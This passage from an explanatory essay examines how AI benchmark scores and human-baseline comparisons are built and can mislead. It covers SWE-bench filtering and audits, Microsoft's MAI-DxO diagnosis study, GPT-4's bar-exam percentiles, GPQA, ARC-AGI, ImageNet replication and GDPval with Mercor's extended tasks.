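Later evidence from Spain is more encouraging. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of research on diabetic retinopathy, describes a before-and-after study of over 42,000 patients. Their general practitioners (GPs) used NaIA-RD, a tool that checks image quality and looks for disease. The GPs detected significantly more cases with it, while specificity stayed high. A doctor was already part of the process, so patients with unreadable images still had someone to consult.

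According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics use it. This is evidence of wide adoption, but it doesn't show how many patients leave without a result.

### Crashed, repeated and unreported runs

How to count a crashed run depends on why it crashed. If the system got stuck in a loop or ran out of time, the run is a failure, because a user would have had the same experience. If the tester's own network went down, the run isn't evidence about the system and should be repeated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a sensible version of this approach. The firm retries a failed connection to a model up to 30 times. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long documents, it then scores any remaining errors and missing attempts as zero, so every model is scored out of 500 attempts.

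Often, dropping tasks that won't run has little effect on a score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group uses only 484 of that benchmark's 500 programming tasks, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. A quick calculation shows that leaving out Epoch's 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and for GPT-5 Mini the change was about 0.1.

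Repeated attempts can change a score much more. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chances over k attempts are

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 97%, while the chance of ten successes is about six in a million. "At least one" is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a success, as when a computer checks ten attempted proofs. A right answer among the ten is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is. "At least one" also suits attacks on a computer network, where an intruder only needs to get in once. "Every time" suits work such as payroll, where people rely on each run. A system needs p of about 0.99 to have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row.

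These formulas apply to one task at a time and can give very wrong results when applied to a benchmark's average. On the accounting benchmark of Benchek and colleagues, the leading model's rate of at least one perfect attempt in eight was 20.1%. If every task had the same p, that would imply p of about 2.8%, and the chance of eight perfect attempts would be below one in a trillion. The actual rate was 1.9%. The model's successes were concentrated in a few tasks that it could do reliably, which is more useful than a small chance of success at everything.

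Readers can only make these calculations if they know about all the attempts. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite research by Singh and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous AI answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Retesting the winner on new questions would remove this bias.

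Choosing the best settings for each test has a similar effect. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Users can also choose a high effort setting, so the scores are achievable, but one setting may not achieve all of them. The surrounding software can matter even more. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, independent testers measured 99.9% for Astra with an especially powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

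OpenAI also changed several figures after first publishing the post. Astra's reported hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The changes are weak evidence of deliberate inflation, because OpenAI said they were fixes and some of them helped its rival Anthropic. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI's technical document didn't even give the number of questions in the internal test.

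### Removing broken tasks from SWE-bench

Testers sometimes remove questions because they are faulty. SWE-bench is a benchmark that gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a report of a problem, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. Some of these tests are unfair. One task is to fix a program that ignores a setting called "copy", but the hidden test passes only if the fix displays a warning with exact wording that the report never mentions. Failing this task is not evidence of poor programming, so removing the task is legitimate.

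OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's creators filtered the tasks:

1. They hired 93 software developers and drew a random sample of 1,699 tasks.
2. Three developers independently judged whether each task's description was clear enough and whether its tests would reject valid fixes.
3. A task was out if any one of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the sample.
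4. From the remainder they kept as many tasks as possible that would take a developer over an hour, and filled the other places at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the filtered version. OpenAI took this as support for its suspicion that the original had understated what models could do.

The filter removed some solvable tasks along with the impossible ones. If GPT-4o had failed every removed task, its overall score of 16% would have come entirely from the 31.7% of tasks that passed the filter, and it would have scored about 50% on those. It actually scored 33.2%, which accounts for only 10.5 of the 16 points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed tasks, which implies that GPT-4o solved about 8% of them. This estimate is rough because the final 500 tasks were not chosen purely at random from those that passed. OpenAI called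 the filtering "likely to be overzealous".

The filtered benchmark also has a smaller share of long tasks. Developers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with more than 90% of the final 500. OpenAI notes that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so the shift to shorter tasks can't fully explain the increase. But among tasks of the same length, clear requests are easier than vague ones, and working out what a vague request means is part of a programmer's job. SWE-bench Verified therefore measures how well a model fixes well-described problems. Filters like this can raise people's scores too, so a human baseline from the unfiltered tasks wouldn't be a fair comparison.

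Even careful filtering left faulty tasks behind. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI judged that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

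If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so on that assumption the best model had solved nearly 97% of the remaining tasks. But models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model the company examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions from memory. Flawed tests lowered the scores and memorised answers raised them, so correcting only for the flawed tests would overstate the models' ability.

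The audit was also one-sided because it examined only tasks that a model had trouble with. It could find tests that rejected good fixes but was unlikely to find tests that accepted bad ones. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

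This time the reviewers looked for both correct fixes that failed and incorrect fixes that passed. The human engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best model had scored 80.3% on the benchmark. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a good programmer can sometimes guess what a vague request means. Others were probably incomplete fixes, which an audit of failures alone would have left in the score.

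## Checking who the people were and how they worked

A claim that AI beats "doctors" or "people" compares it with a particular group working under the test's rules. Lowering that group's score by ten points adds ten points to the AI's lead without any change in the AI. Testers can lower the human score by recruiting people who don't specialise in the tasks, hurrying them, or taking away the tools they normally use. They can also raise it, for example by counting a task as solved when anyone on a large panel solves it.

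Incentives also affect how carefully people work. Someone paid a flat fee per question has little reason to check a hard answer twice, whereas a professional who gets it wrong may lose a client.

### What published baselines leave out

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often call their models "super-human" based on such comparisons. Romero and colleagues, citing this review, say that baselines commonly use small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, give people and models different sets of questions, and report scores without stating their uncertainty.

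Suppose five people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 19 points either side of their average, so an AI that leads by 10 points may not be better than the group they came from. With 50 people, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either side. A larger sample only helps if it comes from the right group, since a precise estimate of how well students do is little use for a claim about engineers.

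In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks for visual question answering, where a system answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human baseline. About 28 more gave a human score but not the number of participants, so only about a fifth said how many people took the test. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues rightly add that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody can tell from the reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, covers most of these details.

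### The same questions under four conditions

Kang and colleagues then measured how much the missing details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and gave them to people under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around it, or for as long as the person liked. People saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

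| Human accuracy | Image shown for 80 ms | Image shown as long as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Question after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the difference is larger than it looks. If people guess whenever they don't know, a score of 66.9% means they knew about 34% of the answers, and 81.0% means they knew 62%.

Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 beat people who had only an 80-millisecond glimpse, but only six beat people who knew the question and took their time. An unreported rule about how people did the task can therefore decide whether a model is "superhuman", although nobody would publish a parity claim based on such a short glimpse.

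Even in the best of the four conditions, people saw images at most 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in. They scored 60.6% on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, while the benchmark's own report gives a human score of 98.95%. The two scores come from different questions and answer formats, but the small screen probably explains much of the gap. Some of the six models that beat people might not have done so if people could have enlarged the images.

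The answer key can also lower the human score. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks about social situations, morality, humour and similar subjects. On average, people's judgments agreed with only 69.7% of the official answers. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, which is worse than guessing. One remark in that test was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

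A model that scored 90% on such a test would beat people by 20 points, but the lead would mainly show that the model agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. Ying and colleagues deliberately picked subjective tasks, so disagreement is probably much rarer in arithmetic or chemistry.

### Doctors without their books

Microsoft's diagnosis study shows the combined effect of several choices about the human comparison group. In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

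Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the test. They took 304 consecutive cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value. Each case ran as follows:

1. The doctor or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. They ask questions or order tests, and a language model with access to the full case replies. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model invents a plausible result.
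3. They commit to one diagnosis.
4. A second language model compares it with the published one and gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. Its most accurate version scored 85.5%. The 21 human doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

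The doctors came from the US and the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. There was a good reason for this ban, since the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but it also took away tools doctors use every day.

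The doctors also worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while MAI-DxO's headline score covers all 304. Romero and colleagues include this kind of mismatch in their list of failings, but here it didn't make the AI look better, because the AI tended to do slightly better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the doctors had no textbooks, colleagues or feedback, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The first objection is serious, but the second is weaker because the gap in scores is so wide that a larger sample of the same kind of doctor would almost certainly have lost too. If the 21 were a random sample and more than about 13% of generalists could score above 41% under these conditions, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the 21 did.

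The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system finds rare diseases but fails to recognise common ones. Some of the cases were common illnesses, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but none of the patients was healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there.

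### What happened when the doctors got their books back

A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addressed some of these objections. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the AI was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while the Korean news site iNews24 led with "up to 3.7 times" in 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Both figures are correct. The iNews24 figure is for doctors who had no references, and the Reuters figure fits doctors who could use textbooks and search the web.

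| Version and cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, NEJM cases, no references | 20% | 85.5% | 66 points |
| 2026, NEJM cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| 2026, NEJM cases, textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% | 47 points |
| 2026, US emergency admissions | 47% | 80% | 33 points |

Access to references raised the doctors' scores by 14 points, so the ban on them accounted for a little under a quarter of the AI's 61-point lead. The lead was smaller still on the emergency cases, though at 33 points it was very large. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes these cases as a second collection, drawn from hospital records with the patients' names removed, so a journal did not pick them for their teaching value.

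The doctors in the newer comparison were also generalists. According to the iNews24 article, TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. Older research suggests that using generalists could make a large difference. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues, in which AI was about as accurate as non-expert doctors but 15.8 points less accurate than experts. The models in those studies were much weaker than today's, so the result indicates only how much accuracy can differ between two groups of doctors.

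Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team. The journal publishes a case only once somebody has established the diagnosis, so the people who originally worked on these patients, with specialists, laboratories and sometimes weeks to think, must have solved nearly all of the cases. Depending on the comparison, "human performance" on the same cases could be 20%, 36% or close to 100%.

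*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects to the format instead. It argues that text-only simulations make doctors work on the AI's "home turf", and calls the conclusions of such studies scientifically invalid. These doctors couldn't examine a patient or notice how ill someone looked, but "invalid" goes too far, because working out a diagnosis from reported findings is a real part of the job. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO does this part better than a generalist working alone. Microsoft and a Boston hospital have started a study of real patients to find out about the rest of the job.

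### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The choice of people matters even more when a result is given as a percentile, because a percentile only has meaning relative to a particular group. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test-takers.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th percentile came from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most people first take it in July, after finishing law school, so the February group includes many who failed in July and are trying again. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

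| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | No estimate |
| July test-takers | Below the 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

First-time test-takers are the natural comparison group for the claim that GPT-4 did as well as a typical law graduate. For a claim about qualified lawyers, the last row is closer, though it is a harsh comparison because it excludes everyone with a low score. GPT-4's score of 298 was above the pass mark in every state that used this exam, regardless of the comparison group, so some sceptics were wrong to take the re-analysis to mean that it hadn't really passed. Martínez also questioned the grading of the essays, so the right-hand column is less certain than the middle one.

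GPT-4 is long out of date, and these percentiles don't measure the performance of current models. But the same error is easy to make with any exam that people can retake.

### Questions that experts had already answered

Test builders sometimes use people to choose the questions and then report the same people's scores. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a PhD student. Experts wrote the questions, and two other experts in the field and three highly educated people from other fields answered each one. The non-experts could search the web for as long as they liked. GPQA Diamond, the set of the 198 hardest and most reliable questions, includes only questions where both experts agreed with the answer and most of the non-experts got it wrong.

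Experts scored about 81% on Diamond and non-experts about 22%, but the filter distorts both figures. Non-experts scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because the builders kept questions that non-experts had failed. The experts' score is too high because the builders also selected questions based on the experts' answers. It is below 100% because a question could still be kept if an expert answered it wrongly but agreed with the correct answer after seeing the explanation.

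Suppose a pool has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and experts have a 90% chance of answering each easy one correctly and a 30% chance on each hard one. Their true average is 60%. Filtering the pool to keep only questions that two experts both answer correctly leaves 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, so 90% of the remaining questions are easy.

| Who answers | Which questions | Score |
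|---|---|---|
| Any experts | The whole pool | 60% |
| New experts | Those that passed the filter | 84% |
| The two original experts | Those that passed the filter | 100% |

Scores rise from 60% to 84% because the remaining questions are easier for experts. The further rise to 100% is luck, because the filter kept questions that the original pair happened to get right. Testing new people on the same questions removes that luck.

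OpenAI did this in 2024, when it recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored about 70%, the expert figure that Romero and colleagues quote. Some of the 11-point drop could also reflect different people or conditions. Romero and colleagues put the best models at 85–88%, which is 4 to 7 points ahead of the original experts and 15 to 18 ahead of the new ones. In this case, a sceptic who insisted on the original baseline would have understated AI's lead.

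The expert score also combines results from different specialists, with physicists answering the physics questions and chemists the chemistry ones. No single person could be expected to reach 70% on all 198 questions, given how badly clever people from other fields did. GPQA Diamond therefore compares AI with a team of specialists, a tougher standard than the generalists working alone in Microsoft's study. Someone who quotes both results as "AI beats experts" is using "experts" in two different senses.

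### Puzzles that somebody can solve

The ARC-AGI tests can make people look much better than they typically are. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The tests became well known as easy for people and hard for AI.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public puzzles from the first version of ARC to 1,729 people. Of these puzzles, 790, or nearly 99%, were solved by at least one person. But the average person got 76% of the easier set right and 64% of the harder one. It is therefore accurate to say both that people can solve almost all of the puzzles and that they get about two thirds of the harder ones right.

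For the second version, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The foundation reports a score of 100% for the human panel, which follows from that rule. The average test-taker scored 60%.

A panel can reach 100% without having any outstanding members. Suppose ten people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is

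$$1 - 0.4^{10} - 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^{9} \approx 99.8\%$$

An AI system that scored 80% would be 20 points behind this panel and 20 points ahead of every person on it. The panel's score combines ten people's attempts, so a fair comparison would either give the AI as many attempts or use the average person's score. The 100% figure is still useful as evidence that the puzzles are solvable and that a failure can't be blamed on a faulty question.

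### Debate champions and canvassers

Testers can avoid many of these arguments by recruiting people who are very good at the task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

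This design is much stronger than most. It tests AI against experts, and if AI beats champions, it very probably beats the average person as well. Donations are also a better measure than a grader's opinion, because they are what canvassers are trying to get. The result still doesn't show that AI would raise more money on a doorstep, where a canvasser can smile and is hard to ignore.

The reasoning applies only when the AI wins. If the AI had lost to the champions, it might still have been better than nearly everyone else.

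### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution. They want to replace "the people who happened to take this test" with everyone in the world. Their scales rate how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as attention or reasoning. A question's level L depends on the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

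$$L = -\log_B p$$

The base B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, one person in 10 can answer a question at level 1 and one in 100 can answer a question at level 2. An AI system's level would then mean the same thing on every test, even one that no person has taken.

An earlier version of the scales assumed that B was 10 on every scale. Romero and colleagues estimate that it is about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. By these figures, only one person in 289 can answer a level 2 question if the difficulty lies in attention, compared with about one in 25 if it lies in knowledge. For comprehension, B is close to 1, so the levels hardly distinguish between people and the scale needs harder questions.

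Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population on these questions. The data come from schoolchildren, volunteers in Britain and other partial samples. Romero and colleagues therefore give a language model each question, a description of the people who answered it and their success rate, and use it to estimate the rate for everyone in the world, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget.

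They checked this method by having models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its older members. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, adjusting the subgroups' scores made them less accurate. The adjusted predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted scores.

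The real task is harder than either check. Each subgroup was part of the sample that the model had to predict. Most of the world's population is very unlike the people in the data, and there is no true figure to compare the estimate with. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that the errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. The method is therefore least reliable for the people whom existing baselines leave out. Testing even a few hundred people in countries missing from the data would show how large the errors are.

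A scale like this suits claims about people in general, such as "AI reasons better than most people". It would be the wrong reference for "AI matches doctors", since most people couldn't diagnose any of Microsoft's cases.

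## Estimating performance on the tasks that were not tested

After finding which tasks a test left out, a reader can try to estimate how the AI would have done on them. Some estimates take a minute of arithmetic, while others take experts months. It makes sense to start with the quick ones, which are sometimes enough to show that the test can't support the claim.

### Setting bounds

The simplest estimate uses only the share of the claimed tasks that the test covers and the AI's score on them. Suppose a test covers 40% of the claimed tasks and the AI gets 95% of the tested ones right. The tested tasks contribute 0.4 × 95 = 38 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The other 60% contribute nothing if the AI fails them all and 60 points if it gets them all right, so its overall accuracy lies between 38% and 98%. The range is always as wide as the untested share, so a better score on the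 same test moves the range up but doesn't narrow it.

The bounds on the AI's lead over people are wider still, because people's accuracy on the untested tasks is also unknown. If people get 90% right on the tested part, the AI's 5-point lead there adds 2 points to its overall lead. On the rest, its lead could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the overall lead lies between −58 and +62. With c for coverage and g_t for the lead on the tested part, as before, a test proves that the AI is ahead overall only if

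$$c\,g_t > 100\,(1-c), \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{100}{100+g_t}$$

A 5-point lead would need coverage above 95%. Claude's 63-point lead over Mercor's accountants would need about 61%, and four month-end-close scenarios almost certainly cover far less than that.

Reasonable assumptions can narrow the range. If the untested tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing should get about 25% of them right, which raises the lower limit from 38% to 53%. If the untested tasks are no easier for the AI than the tested ones, the upper limit falls from 98% to 95%. Anyone who uses such an assumption should state it, because the narrower range depends on it.

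Bounds on a score are more informative when few tasks are missing. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, and its main score is the share that an AI completes at least as well as a paid professional did. In July 2026, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1%, or 35 successes, but only on 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, and if it had completed them all, 23.8%. Even the lower bound was well above the next model's 8.3%. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so 16.1% was also a reasonable estimate of the final score. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 successes out of 240.

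### Reweighting the results

If the testers published separate scores for each kind of task, a reader can combine them in realistic proportions, as with the error rates for different groups of speakers. Suppose a test of an AI that answers customers' requests has these invented results:

| Kind of request | Share of the test | Share of real requests | AI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets | 60% | 30% | 98% |
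| Billing questions | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Complaints | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Suspected fraud | None | 10% | Unknown |

The AI scores 87.8% on the test, mostly because of the password resets. Weighted by their real proportions, the first three kinds contribute 29.4 + 24 + 15 = 68.4 points. Fraud could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall accuracy is between 68.4% and 78.4%, well below the test score.

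Dividing 68.4 by the 90% of requests that the test represents gives 76%, which is the AI's overall score only if it handles fraud as well as it handles the other requests on average. Nothing in the test supports that assumption. Reweighting can correct the proportions of the kinds of request that were tested, but there is no score for the others. This problem is common, since most of the work on Mercor's map has little or no coverage.

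Reweighting also gives more influence to task types with few test examples. If the test had only ten complaints and the AI handled five of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on complaints would run from about 24% to 76%. Because complaints make up 30% of real requests, that uncertainty alone could move the overall figure by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The method also assumes that the tested complaints resemble real ones. If the testers chose short, polite complaints, reweighting would increase the effect of the resulting error on the overall figure.

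One could instead predict the missing scores from features that tested and untested tasks share, such as how long they take a person. This works only if the feature is related to AI performance on those tasks. Longer coding tasks are usually harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the RLI, where success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. A model that writes a long program in minutes can still fail to transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses GPT-5.4 to rate software and research tasks on about 25 factors that might make them difficult for AI. Ratings like these could help predict scores on similar tasks, but they would need checking before anyone applied them to nursing or sales.

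### Repeating the ImageNet test

A method that takes more work is to make new tasks using the same procedure as the old ones and run the system again. A drop in the score then suggests that the original result depended on the particular tasks in the test. The best-known example began in 2015 with *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". Their system made five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. All five were wrong for 4.94% of photographs, compared with 5.1% for people.

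The human error rate of 5.1% came from one researcher, who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 points either side, so the model's lead of 0.16 points could be due to chance. A second person, who had practised less, had an error rate of 12% on a smaller sample. Many of the categories are breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart without training. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

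Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting candidates from Flickr and asking paid workers which ones showed the named object. The accuracy of the models' top guesses was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original test.

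The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new photographs, and each point of improvement on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. If the lower scores had come from researchers spending years tuning their models to the old test, the newest models should have gained much less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new photographs were probably a little harder, and that this small difference was enough to lower the models' accuracy.

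Small choices in how the test was built had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues made three versions, which differed in how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. In the main version, workers agreed about as often as they had for the original photographs, and accuracy fell by about 12 points on average. With a stricter rule, accuracy fell by about 3 points, and with the photographs that had the highest agreement, it rose by about 2.

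Even the main version was less well matched than it seemed. Each photograph's agreement rate came from a small number of workers, so some photographs passed because their workers happened to be generous. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A new test can therefore make a system look worse than it is if the new tasks are accidentally harder than the old ones.

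A human-level claim depends on whether people's scores fall too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) trained five people to use the 1,000 categories and tested them on both sets of photographs. It also corrected the scoring to accept any object in the picture, since the original answer key allowed only one. The people did almost equally well on both sets, but every model did worse on the new one. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best person overall. On the 590 object categories, which exclude animals, people were still about 4 points ahead on the old photographs and further ahead on the new ones. The 2015 claim was therefore about five years premature, even for this narrow task.

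### GDPval and Mercor's extension

The same kind of check is now possible for professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI built its benchmark of professional tasks:

1. They chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector, they took the best-paid occupations by total wages, excluding any in which less than 60% of the work was digital. This left 44 occupations.
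3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.
4. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time on them. Models have improved a lot since then. Mercor has written an extended version of the benchmark with tasks that developers have not seen, and compares five recent models on both versions:

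| | Public tasks | Mercor's version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Memorisation is an obvious possible explanation, because anyone can download the public tasks, and developers can train on them or on close imitations. This would raise different models' scores on the public tasks by different amounts, without helping much on new tasks. The change in ranking is consistent with this, since Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on Mercor's. On ImageNet, where tuning to the old test turned out not to be the main problem, the ranking stayed almost the same.

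Harder tasks could also produce the drop. If they lower every model's score by the same number of points, they can't explain the change in ranking, but they may well reveal differences between models that easy tasks don't. For example, Fable 5 could be worse than another model at formatting a simple report but better at a complicated analysis.

The third possible explanation is a difference in grading, which could account for most of the drop. OpenAI recommends grading by human experts but also offers an automatic grader, which agrees with them 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two human experts. An automatic grader can also overrate new models in particular. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automatic judge for the RLI so that its average score for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The same judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while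 human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. If the public GDPval scores came from a lenient grader and Mercor's from a strict one, a drop of 10 points or more would not be surprising.

Mercor's leaderboard lists the scores but not how the company wrote or graded the new tasks, so it doesn't show what caused the drops. If difficulty and grading lowered every model's score by the same amount, and Fable 5 gained nothing from the public tasks, its drop of 13.3 points would be due to difficulty and grading alone. Memorisation would then account for roughly 9 to 14 points of the other models' drops. Both assumptions are shaky, but memorisation seems likely to have contributed.

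Better evidence would not take much work to gather. The same experts could grade a mixed sample of old and new tasks without knowing which were which, and a few professionals could complete both sets to show whether the new tasks are harder for people. It would also help to test a model trained before the public tasks appeared, since it could not have memorised them and any drop in its score on the new tasks would have another cause.

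The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models are worse than professionals. If an AI and a professional are equally good, each wins equally often, so the AI's combined share of wins and ties depends on how many ties there are. If Mercor also counts wins and ties together, Opus 5's 62.9% means that it lost 37.1% of comparisons. It would then be level with the professionals if about 26% of comparisons were ties, and ahead if fewer were.

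GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do. Its tasks involve no physical work and don't require talking to people, using a company's own software, handling personal data or drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge. Each request contains all the context the AI needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. New tasks written the same way have the same omissions, even if the testers keep them secret.

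### Testing whole pieces of work

The most expensive method is to give the AI complete pieces of real work and judge the results as a client or employer would. GDPval does this in part, and three other projects go further in different ways.

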